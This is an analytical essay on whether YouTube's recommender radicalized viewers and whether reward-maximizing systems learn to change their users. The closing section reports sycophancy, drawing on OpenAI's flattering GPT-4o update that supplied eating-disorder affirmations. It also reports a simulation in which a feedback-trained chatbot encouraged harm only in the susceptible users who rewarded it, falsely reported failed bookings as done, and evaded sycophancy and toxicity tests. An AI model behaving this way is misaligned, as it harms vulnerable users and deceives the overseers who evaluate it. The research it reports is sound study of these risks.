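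| Chen and colleagues | Clicks on recommendations that lead to a more extreme kind of channel | 1,181 Americans with a browser extension | What the person was watching and subscribed to | July–December 2020 | 2, 3 |
| Brown and colleagues | Change in recommendations with each click | 1,639 users on their own accounts | The starting video and other users | Fall 2020 | 2 |
| Haroon and colleagues | Politics of recommended videos and share from problematic channels | 100,000 trained sock puppets | Other puppets and the start of the trail | Before August 2022 | 2 |
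| Yu and colleagues | Share of news in what people watched | 1,188 YouTube users | Randomly assigned control group | November 2022–January 2023 | 3, for mainstream news only |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024 | Partisanship of the videos watched | Bots with real people's histories | The same people's own choices | Early 2023 | 2, 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Opinions on gun control and the minimum wage | 8,883 visitors to a copy of YouTube | Balanced recommendations | June 2021–May 2024 | 4 |
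| Chandio and Nithyanand | Anger and grievance in the videos watched | 1,100 Americans surveyed twice | People whose views stayed about the same | August 2021–August 2022 | 4 |

None of these studies tests link 1, which would require YouTube's internal scores, or link 5. The critics were also writing about the YouTube of 2016 to 2018. Only two of the datasets, Ribeiro's comments and the 2021 Nielsen panel, reach back before October 2018, and neither includes recommendations from that time.

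### Apparent conflicts and real ones

Haroon's team reported that 36% of its sock puppets encountered a problematic channel, while Chen's team found rabbit holes among 3% of people. Both numbers can be right because the teams used different criteria. Haroon's team counted a puppet if YouTube recommended such a channel to it even once, whereas Chen's team counted people only if they clicked on such a recommendation and didn't already subscribe to any channel of that kind.

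Yesilada and Lewandowsky describe another study, which found extremist videos within two clicks of videos that governments and charities had made to counter extremism. This is useful to people who make such videos, but it could be true even if almost no viewer ever took that route.

Some studies disagree even when they estimate similar things, such as how YouTube's recommendations respond to a history of fringe viewing. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* tested personalized accounts on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had engaged with far-right material. *Radical bubbles on YouTube* (Ledwich, Zaitsev and Laukemper, 2022) also tested personalized recommendations, using personas with different tastes, but found only a weak filter bubble for those that watched conspiracy and QAnon videos. One possible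 reason for the difference is that YouTube's 2019 measures mainly targeted conspiracy theories and misinformation, so the filter bubble may have persisted for far-right personas but mostly disappeared for conspiracy personas.

The 2022 study also weakens Ledwich and Zaitsev's 2019 result. They had expected people with accounts to get much the same recommendations as anonymous viewers. But in the 2022 study, every political persona was recommended fewer mainstream media videos than an anonymous viewer, except the persona that watched mainstream media. The 2019 data therefore probably overstated how much YouTube steered people with political tastes toward mainstream outlets.

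Researchers also disagree about whether far-right viewing was growing before 2019. Munger and Phillips found that views of Alt-lite and Alt-right videos fell steeply after mid-2017. In the Nielsen panel, the far right's share of watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. Part of the difference comes from counting views in one case and minutes in the other. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported that the median time people spent on a far-right video rose from two minutes to three. If the average rose by the same factor, the number of far-right views grew, relative to all watch time, by a factor of only

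$$\frac{0.30 / 0.17}{3 / 2} \approx 1.18$$

An 18% increase still differs from a steep fall. The panel covers American desktop computers, while view counts are worldwide, and Munger and Phillips may have missed videos from banned channels. Nobody has worked out how much of the remaining difference each explains.

### Amplified compared with what

Before they can say that a recommender amplifies or moderates something, researchers have to decide what people would see without it. Take a hypothetical viewer who subscribes to a few far-right channels. Of every 100 videos that YouTube recommends to him, 8 are far-right. Whether that is a lot depends on the baseline:

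| Baseline | Far-right videos per 100 | 8 divided by the baseline | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random videos from the whole site | 0.5 | 16 | Amplifies |
| Search results for a political topic | 4 | 2 | Amplifies |
| Newest political videos on the site | 5 | 1.6 | Amplifies |
| Newest videos from his subscriptions | 16 | 0.5 | Moderates |
| What he chooses to watch | 20 | 0.4 | Moderates |

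The recommendations are the same in every row. A critic could report that YouTube shows this man 16 times as much far-right video as he would see by chance, and the company could reply that it shows him less than half as much as he wants.

Random videos are a poor baseline for most purposes. Few uploads are political, so a system that shows political videos to people interested in politics will seem to amplify every kind of politics. Search results, which Chaslot used, are closer to what a viewer might otherwise see. But another algorithm ranks them, and the viewer has already expressed an interest by typing the query.

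A chronological feed can still reflect a platform's algorithm. On most platforms, it contains only the accounts a person follows, and Lum and Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, point out that people may follow those accounts because the algorithm showed them in the first place. Chronological order is easy to understand, and lawmakers have tended to treat it as neutral. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a 2021 bill in Congress, would have made platforms liable for some of what their algorithms promote, but exempted chronological order and ranking by overall popularity.

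They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 accounts that all have the same range of interests. In each round, every account posts a number that stands for its current interest, and the system shows each user the posts closest to the user's own. A few accounts get an unfair bonus. Formally, the system ranks posts for user *i* from the lowest value to the highest of

$$|v_i - v_j| - b\,I_j$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the two users' numbers, *b* is the size of the bonus, and $I_j$ is 1 for a favoured account and 0 for any other. Users follow each account they see with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the favoured accounts appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological one.

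When the bonus had been constant all along, the measured amplification was zero, however large the bonus, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. If the earlier rounds had been run without a bonus, the same large bonus would have shown up as roughly four times the exposure. When the bonus had been large in the past but was small during the measurement, the favoured accounts even seemed to be at a disadvantage.

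Studies of YouTube that use people's current habits as the baseline have the same problem. Chen and colleagues used subscriptions, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues used people's own choices in the 2024 bot experiment. If past recommendations had led the hypothetical viewer to half of the far-right videos in his subscription feed, then without those videos the feed would contain about 9 far-right videos per 100 instead of 16, and the apparent moderating effect would almost disappear.

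No baseline suits every question. A legislator who wants to require chronological feeds should compare recommendations with a chronological feed. To find out whether YouTube changed people's tastes, researchers need to compare users with similar users who got different recommendations from the start. For content that is harmful in itself, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline and counting how many people see it.

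### Borrowed labels

The teams that counted extreme videos relied on many of the same judgments about what was extreme. Ribeiro's team labeled its channels in 2019, as did Ledwich and Zaitsev, and the teams led by Hosseinmardi, Chen and Haroon all reused those lists. *YouNICon* (2023), a dataset of almost 600,000 videos, also took its 1,912 channels from those that Ledwich's project had identified as producing conspiracy content. A mistake in the original lists can therefore appear in several studies that seem to confirm one another.

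Some mistakes probably come from labeling whole channels instead of individual videos. "The Golden One" is the fifth most viewed channel on Ribeiro's Alt-right list, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that most of its early videos were about working out or video games. The study would count anyone who commented on one of those videos as exposed to the Alt-right. The *YouNICon* team labeled 3,161 videos individually, because a channel that promotes conspiracy theories also makes other videos.

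Combining lists also makes categories broader. Chen's team classified a channel as alternative if it was on at least one of three source lists. About three quarters of the resulting 322 channels were on just one. Joe Rogan's show was on all three and accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify the Intellectual Dark Web, a group that includes Joe Rogan. Ribeiro's study treats his show as a possible start of the path to extremism, while Chen's and Haroon's treat it as a possible end.

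In the Nielsen panel, this choice changes both the total and the growth. Adding the anti-woke channels, the category that includes the Intellectual Dark Web, raises the 2019 total from 0.30% of watch time to 1.32%. It also makes the growth since 2016 look faster, because the combined share nearly tripled from 0.48% while the far-right share didn't quite double. The combined number of viewers also grew, while the far-right community on its own shrank slightly.

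It is better to report these channels separately from white nationalist ones, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did. Most of them don't promote violence between groups, and combining the two makes the gateway claim untestable, because a viewer who moves from Rogan to David Duke would not change category. The case for combining them is that their hosts gave white nationalists a friendly hearing, as Lewis documented, and that their viewers were more than twice as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites.

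### Outside evidence on the 2019 change

YouTube reported that its 2019 changes cut the time non-subscribers spent watching recommended borderline videos by 70%. Faddoul and colleagues provide the best outside check, and their results partly support the company. This is notable because one co-author, Guillaume Chaslot, is the former YouTube engineer who helped start the dispute.

Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, a program opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels, without logging in, and recorded the first 20 recommendations. The team kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often each day. A text classifier then estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. When the team tested the classifier on 340 hand-labeled videos, it caught 86% of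 the conspiratorial ones, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

At the end of 2018, nearly 10% of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019, more than two months after YouTube's announcement. It briefly reached 3% around the start of June, just as the company published its first figure, and then partly rebounded. When the team gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common by early 2020 than when YouTube announced the change.

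YouTube seems to have reduced conspiracy recommendations channel by channel. The ten channels that got the most of them before April 2019 went from over 20% of the total to less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. YouTube might not have counted these five channels' videos as borderline, which could explain part of the gap between the 70% reduction it reported and the 40% the team found. YouTube also measured watch time among real users, while Faddoul's program recorded what a visitor with no history would see.

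This is good evidence that YouTube had been recommending many conspiracy videos alongside ordinary news, and that it could stop when it chose to. But the data begin less than four months before the announcement, in what may have been an unusual period, so they can't show what YouTube recommended in 2016. They also provide little evidence about white nationalism, because most of the videos were about subjects like ancient aliens, religious prophecy and QAnon.

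The Nielsen panel covers 2016 to 2018, and the far-right community didn't grow in those years. But in an early draft of that study, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi's team wrote that YouTube made up an increasing share of the online news that far-right viewers consumed. If these viewers had simply been following the same tastes on every site, YouTube's share should have stayed about the same. Recommendations could explain the increase, but so could creators who moved from writing articles to making videos.

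### Never large, or fixed in time

This record could mean either that YouTube's recommendations never radicalized many people, or that they did until 2019, when the company fixed the problem just before researchers had the tools to measure it.

The economist Noah Smith argued for the first reading in Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, comparing the worry about YouTube to earlier worries about Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games. He thought the second reading requires too many excuses, because its supporters have to dismiss the studies of the old system for their methods and then explain away the studies of the new system by pointing to the fix.

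The 2021 panel study used data from before the change, and Ledwich and Zaitsev's data came from after it. Smith reversed the two. Correcting this mostly helps his case, because a panel of 300,000 people is much better evidence about the old YouTube than a few weeks of anonymous recommendations. His other main argument is that views of far-right videos would have kept growing after 2017 if YouTube were effective at radicalizing people. This argument is weaker, because YouTube was also banning far-right channels, and the time people spent watching far-right videos did grow.

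Bans also make it harder to test whether YouTube's recommender improved. By January 2021, 77 of the 290 extremist channels on Chen's list had disappeared from YouTube, compared with 20 of the 322 alternative ones, though some owners may have deleted their own channels. People saw few extremist videos in 2020 partly because fewer were available, and this could be mistaken for the effect of a better recommender.

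The two readings are partly about different videos. The evidence that YouTube fixed something is strongest for conspiracy theories, while the evidence that there was never a large effect is strongest for the far right. Both could be correct. Nobody can recreate the old system to find out, but records from the time could still separate the readings:

- **Nielsen's logs.** The published figures on how people reached far-right videos combine all four years. If YouTube fixed a real problem, the share of people whose first far-right or conspiracy video came straight after another YouTube video should have dropped in spring 2019, with no similar drop in arrivals from other websites. If recommendations had never mattered much, there should be little change.
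- **Subscription dates.** YouTube knows when each subscriber to an extremist channel joined and what they had clicked on just before. Under the second reading, many would have subscribed before 2019, soon after following a recommendation.
- **Countries.** YouTube began the change in the United States. If the old recommendations were recruiting viewers, new subscriptions to the affected channels should have fallen there before they fell elsewhere.
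- **YouTube's own tests.** If the company tried the new ranking on a random group of users first, it could compare what they and everyone else were watching a year later. This would be the most convincing evidence.

### Hosting and paying

Some critics think the question of what YouTube recommends has become a distraction. Cameron Ballard's *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem* (2023) argues that the company does more harm by storing extremist videos for free, giving their makers a place to build a community and sharing advertising money with them than by recommending the videos. Ballard had helped the congressional committee on the January 6 attack look for YouTube creators who promoted the attack. YouTube had been a major host of QAnon videos in 2020, and it removed many QAnon channels only after they had built an audience.

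On this view, a recommender that shows extremist content only to subscribers is little improvement, since it promotes that content "precisely to the people who are most likely to believe it". Ballard argues that it would be absurd for a ratings company like Nielsen to offer advertisers an audience called "American white nationalist", yet YouTube earns money from such an audience and can call it an accident of the algorithm. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about money, adding that creators also use their videos to promote merchandise and ask for donations.

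The viewing data support part of this argument. Subscribers did most of the watching in Chen's panel, so much of it would probably continue even if YouTube removed every recommendation, whereas removing the channels would end all of it on YouTube. Hosting also matters in countries that the research has barely covered. Researchers built their lists mainly from American channels in English, and Ballard notes that Latin American commentators similar to those YouTube has banned in the United States are still on the site.

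But people can go elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite a study of Parler, a right-wing social network, which found that shutting it down hardly reduced how much conspiracy content its users consumed, because they turned to other sources. YouTube would be harder to replace because of its size and the income it provides, though nobody has measured how much harder. Ballard's argument also concerns the total amount of viewing, most of which comes from people who are already committed. For someone who has never heard of these channels, a recommendation may matter more than whether the videos are on the site. There is also no more direct evidence that hosting videos changes beliefs than that recommending them does.

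## The argument that an optimizer will learn to change its users

Writers on AI risk warn that a system trained to maximize some measure may learn to raise it by changing people, and they often cite social media as an early example. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length. Russell writes that social media algorithms typically maximize clicks, and that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

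Critics such as Tufekci made the simpler claim that YouTube recommends extreme videos because they hold people's attention. That could be true even if nobody's tastes changed, whereas in Russell's version the change in the viewer raises the reward. In *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, another discussion on the forum, a commenter guessed that training would produce the same system even if extreme content didn't make people more predictable, because such content also gets immediate clicks. Extreme recommendations alone are therefore not evidence for Russell's version.

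Spelled out, his argument needs five premises:

1. The system maximizes a proxy objective, such as clicks, that assigns no cost to changing the user.
2. What the system shows people can change what they later choose.
3. Some users bring in more reward after such a change than they would have otherwise.
4. The learning method can find the recommendations that produce these changes.
5. The most rewarding changes make people more extreme.

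The third premise requires a change that makes people click more on what the site can offer them, or watch it for longer. Making people more predictable isn't enough, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward.

Russell says little in support of the fifth. He allows, in an aside also quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, that some articles might reliably attract "die-hard centrists", but he finds it hard to imagine what those articles would be. He doesn't consider people whose strongest interests aren't political, such as devoted chess fans, who may be just as predictable as partisans.

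### Short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders

The fourth premise depends largely on how far ahead the training target reaches. A short-sighted recommender, which engineers call "myopic", scores each video by the response it predicts right away. A far-sighted one also counts what the user does later. Engineers usually build the second kind with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns which actions lead to the most total reward. The score for showing video *a* to a user in state *s* is then

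$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the user's state afterwards, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. With γ = 0, the system is short-sighted.

A hypothetical viewer visits the site twice. On the first visit, the site can recommend a cooking video or a conspiracy video. The conspiracy video has a 20% chance of turning the viewer into a fan who will watch for 14 minutes on the next visit. A viewer who doesn't become a fan, including one who was shown the cooking video, will watch for 6 minutes.

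| First video | Expected minutes now | Expected minutes next time | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Conspiracy | 5 | 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.6 | 5 | 11.8 |

The short-sighted system recommends the cooking video, while the far-sighted one recommends the conspiracy video. The far-sighted system can learn to do this just from data in which people who saw the conspiracy video watched more on their next visit, without any concept of a fan or a conspiracy.

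If the chance of creating a fan is 5% instead of 20%, the conspiracy video adds only 0.4 minutes to the next visit, and both systems recommend cooking. But a fan may keep coming back. Without discounting, the added time reaches 1.2 minutes by the third later visit, which is more than the one minute lost at the start. The recommendation can therefore depend on how many later visits the system counts.

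A short-sighted system can change people too. If the conspiracy video held viewers for 7 minutes on the first visit, both systems would recommend it and both would create fans, though the short-sighted system wouldn't be rewarded for creating them. It has no incentive either to change its users or to leave them as they are.

### What YouTube has published about its training

The ranking system that YouTube's engineers described in 2016 was short-sighted because it scored the watch time expected from a single showing. Three years later, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, still described the existing homepage system as myopic. The researchers replaced its prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over an unspecified number of days, and tested the change on a small share of users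 for three weeks. Engagement time per session was consistently higher for these users than for those with the ordinary ranking.

This shows that a far-sighted version can do better by the company's own measure. It doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, because a video can lead to more viewing by being the first part of a good series. It also doesn't show whether YouTube adopted the new ranking for everyone.

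Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube system that used reinforcement learning. Its target covered the next 4 to 10 hours, but it was only one of many systems that proposed candidate videos to a separate ranking model. In one live test, a version with a better method for recommending several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%. The old and new versions had the same reward, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of looking further ahead.

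Later work at YouTube continued in this direction. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) mentions another reinforcement-learning system for picking candidates, from 2022, and live tests that aimed at total engagement before a session ended. Return visits, a longer-term target, are much harder to optimize because they are sparse and the signal is noisy, according to the abstract of a 2022 paper listed on Google Research's page for Minmin Chen.

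The current language-model system for choosing candidates again predicts the next click, but its engineers give some clicks more influence than others through what He and colleagues call a "handcrafted reward". Netflix's ranking model similarly gives more weight to the kinds of engagement that have gone along with good long-term outcomes, according to *GenRec* (2026). Netflix prefers this to full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable and cheaper. Weights like these can lead a system to favour videos that turn people into loyal viewers, even if the system never plans ahead. Whether a company uses reinforcement learning is therefore no longer a good guide to how far-sighted its recommender is.

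The published record is fairly clear, though, that in the years the critics wrote about, YouTube's main ranking system optimized for short-term results, and that the reinforcement learning YouTube is known to have used by the end of 2018 optimized for results less than a day ahead.

### Simulations of changing users

A system can also become far-sighted by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between an incentive that is present, because changing users would improve performance, and one that is revealed, because the learning method can find it. They tested learners on a game in which each learner plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and learners trained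 with ordinary methods nearly always did.

Then the researchers trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, although each learner was still training only on the current round, because selection favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier cooperation. In a toy news recommender, the same procedure made readers' interests drift faster and further, but only with learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Krueger and his colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulated readers, so the experiment tests whether selection increases it.

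YouTube's engineers also select among versions of their system by testing them on real users and comparing measures such as watch time. If a version changes people's tastes during a three-week test in a way that raises watch time, it scores better on that measure, even if it was trained only on the next click. This process resembles an automated search only loosely, since a company tests far fewer versions, and a change that takes a year wouldn't show up in a three-week test. Still, because of this selection, a short-term training target doesn't entirely rule out Russell's fourth premise.

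Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a far-sighted recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, a simplified version of what some experiments on social media have found. For a left-wing user, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the posts finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. By the second half, the user had become more left-wing, and the recommender showed left-wing posts.

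Nobody programmed this manipulative strategy. The recommender kept learning it when the researchers retrained it, even though a crude alternative got about as much reward by showing random posts for the first third and then sticking with whichever source had done best. An auditor who examined only the second quarter would see left-wing users getting right-wing posts, and might well conclude that the recommender was countering filter bubbles.

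*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of recommender. Each simulated user's taste was represented as an angle that started near 130 degrees. Users at certain other angles chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also adjusted their tastes toward what they expected to be shown.

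| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, with content that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that a company might not accept voluntarily. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and write that how much of it occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

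Other assumptions produce a more reassuring result. Before their live test, Ie and colleagues simulated users who stay longer when the material is good. In that simulation, the far-sighted systems learned to recommend better material than the short-sighted one did, and the best of them got about 5% more engagement. A system that looks ahead will favor whatever keeps people engaged over time, which could be a conspiracy theory or a well-made documentary.

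Tastes can also narrow without any planning. The system in the 2021 model by Kalimeris and colleagues amplified tastes even though it only predicted likes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, from February 2026, uses real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records to simulate the feedback loop between users and a recommender. At each step, simulated users either follow a recommendation or choose for themselves, and the recommender periodically retrains on the results. Individual users' choices became less diverse over time with every recommender tested.

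How often the simulated users followed recommendations affected the overall diversity of their choices but not its downward trend. This suggests that much of the decline came from how the users chose for themselves. The researchers had them draw 40% of their options from things they had often chosen before, which would narrow their habits. The simulation also doesn't model radicalization, since listening to fewer bands doesn't make a person more extreme.

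### The premises against the YouTube evidence

The first premise is the best supported, since the watch-time objective included no penalty for changing a viewer. The satisfaction surveys YouTube added later don't fully solve the problem, because a viewer whose tastes have changed can honestly give five stars to a video they would once have hated.

There is also good evidence that recommendations influence what people choose, above all from Yu and colleagues' experiment with news on real YouTube accounts, though effects on attitudes have mostly been small or undetectable. The forum post about Russell also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about a channel they would already have liked. This distinction matters a great deal for deciding whether anyone has been manipulated, but it doesn't affect the reward, because the numbers in the two-step example are the same whether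 the "fan" has been converted or has just discovered the channel.

There is little evidence on whether changing users makes them watch more. In Chen's browsing panel, the heaviest viewers of extremist videos also spent far more time on YouTube than most participants. If the videos caused the extra viewing, a system that maximizes watch time would gain a lot by turning other people into such viewers. But people with that much free time may be more likely to find extremist channels. YouTube's report that watch time rose slightly after it demoted tabloid-style videos is weak evidence against such a gain. To settle the question, someone would have to recommend such videos to a randomly chosen group and compare its total watch time with everyone else's months later, which would be unethical for the worst material.

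The premise about the learning method looks doubtful for YouTube before 2019, given how short its published horizons were. Learning from logs adds another obstacle. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recent system that, like Chen's, can't experiment on users while it trains and learns only from sequences that earlier versions produced. A strategy with many steps may hardly ever appear in such data. If the old system had a one in ten chance of making each of eight required recommendations, the full sequence would turn up once in

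$$10^8 = 100 \text{ million}$$

sequences of that length. If the chance was one in a hundred, it would turn up once in 10 million billion. A system could therefore learn much more easily that one particular video creates fans than it could learn the three-stage strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

The fifth premise fits the evidence worst. The far-right community in the Nielsen panel shrank slightly. The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the people they copied, although that experiment couldn't detect earlier changes in taste. Political channels were also only a small part of what the Nielsen panel watched. If YouTube was learning to change people into more valuable viewers, it was probably turning far more of them into fans of games, music or sport than into extremists.

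### Whether a failed example counts against the mechanism

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend Russell's argument as a warning about future systems. A chess program that looks only one move ahead will rarely sacrifice its queen, but this doesn't show that a program that looks ten moves ahead won't. The old YouTube mostly looked one video ahead, so it didn't meet the fourth premise. If it didn't radicalize many people, that is to be expected, and it is little evidence about a system that does meet the premise. Even the skeptic who wrote the forum post agreed that in a sufficiently sophisticated system this "can and must happen". Krueger and colleagues note that the problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, which would include language models trained on user approval.

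This defence is logically sound, but it undermines Russell's use of social media as a case in which the harm had already happened. If YouTube's recommender optimized over too short a period to test the mechanism, its results can't be evidence for the mechanism.

There is a more serious difficulty, which is that the argument doesn't predict how large the effect will be, and the size determines whether a system has any reason to change people at all. Suppose that a recommender shows a user *n* posts. It first spends *k* of them on posts that the user clicks with probability *q*, in order to make the user keener on posts that currently get clicks with probability *p*. This pays off only if it raises *p* by more than

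$$\frac{k\,(p - q)}{n - k}$$

One of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. If the recommender spends 8 of its 30 posts on right-wing material, it loses 2.4 clicks and has 22 posts left to make them up. The chance of a click on a left-wing post must rise by 11 percentage points, from 40% to 51%. That would be a very large effect for eight posts. If the recommender is instead trained on the next 3,000 posts, and the change lasts, a rise of 0.08 percentage points is enough.

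The forum post's main objection to Russell was that any such gain would be too small to detect amid random variation, and small next to the gain from serving people's present tastes. The first part is less convincing for a large platform. If users' click rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a randomized comparison would need about 245,000 people per group to detect a rise of 0.08 points, and YouTube has around two billion users. The greater obstacle in the published systems was their short horizon of 4 to 10 hours. A viewer might see a few dozen recommendations in that time, for which the threshold is about 11 points rather than 0.08.

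These calculations support Russell's concern about more far-sighted systems, since a longer horizon makes even tiny lasting influences worth having. But they also show that little follows from the mechanism alone. Depending on the assumptions, a far-sighted recommender shows partisans the other side's posts, moves everyone toward a single taste, or recommends better documentaries. Someone who predicted only that the system would change its users could claim any of these as a success. A useful forecast must specify which users will change, in what direction, by how much and over what period.

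YouTube has run an experiment that could have tested such a forecast. For three weeks, Ie and colleagues gave one random group of users far-sighted recommendations and another group short-sighted ones. If Russell is right, the first group's tastes should have changed more, and some of the difference should have remained after both groups went back to the same system. The paper reports how much more engaged the first group was, but not what those users watched or whether their later choices differed.

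## Chatbots as a second case

Companies now train chatbots partly on their users' approval. The worry, as with YouTube, is that a system rewarded for pleasing people may learn to please some of them in ways that harm them. The evidence so far consists of users' stories, simulations, company logs and experiments, much as it did for YouTube. But early on, a chatbot company also gave researchers its own account of a training signal that made its system worse, which YouTube never did.

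### A flattering update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT supplied them. Like Tufekci's second YouTube account, this was a test by someone who wasn't at risk. It showed that ChatGPT would write such affirmations, but not how often it did so or for whom.

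OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published four days later, gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

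A small example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose that the reward for a reply is

$$\text{reward} = (1 - w)\,P + w\,U$$

where *P* is the score from the main signal, *U* is users' approval and *w* is the weight on approval. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. With *w* = 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.82. With *w* = 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.83 to 0.81, and training then makes flattery more common.

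The update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, including its standard sets of test questions and an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of people on the old one. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. The company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong call.

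The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. It measured which version people preferred, how much they used it, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a company trains a model for user approval and then tests it by the same measure, a model that gets approval through flattery will pass. YouTube ran a similar risk when it judged new versions of its recommender by watch time.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to give its hands-on testers more say and to announce subtle updates, since it hadn't announced this one.

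The episode is better evidence on the first link in the critics' argument, that the objective favours harmful material, than anything outsiders have had from YouTube. But OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and several things had changed at once. The company could isolate the effect of the ratings by training the same update without them and comparing the two models, but it doesn't report doing so. Its account also contains no data on whether anyone was harmed.

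OpenAI knew within two days that it had a problem, largely because the flattery was easy to see. If the model had flattered only a few users, far fewer people would have complained.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced this less visible problem in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot to write more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked.

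At first, all of the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In one setting, they told the chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, they asked it to book a ticket, couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the first group and telling the second that their bookings had gone through.

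The researchers then made the therapy-like setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

Some hypothetical approval rates show why such a small group is enough:

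| Users | Share of all users | Approve of an honest reply | Approve of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 2% | 30% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 80% | 10% |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets approval 79.0% of the time, and one that is harmful to everyone gets it 11.6% of the time. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart does best, with

$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.8 = 80.2\%$$

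Harmful replies therefore raise approval only if the chatbot can personalize them. For the same reason, a flat-earth video can bore nearly everyone and still rank first for one viewer in 100. Overall approval rises by 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only that number would see a small improvement.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on published sycophancy and toxicity tests as it had before training. Those tests weren't written to imitate the users it had learned to single out.

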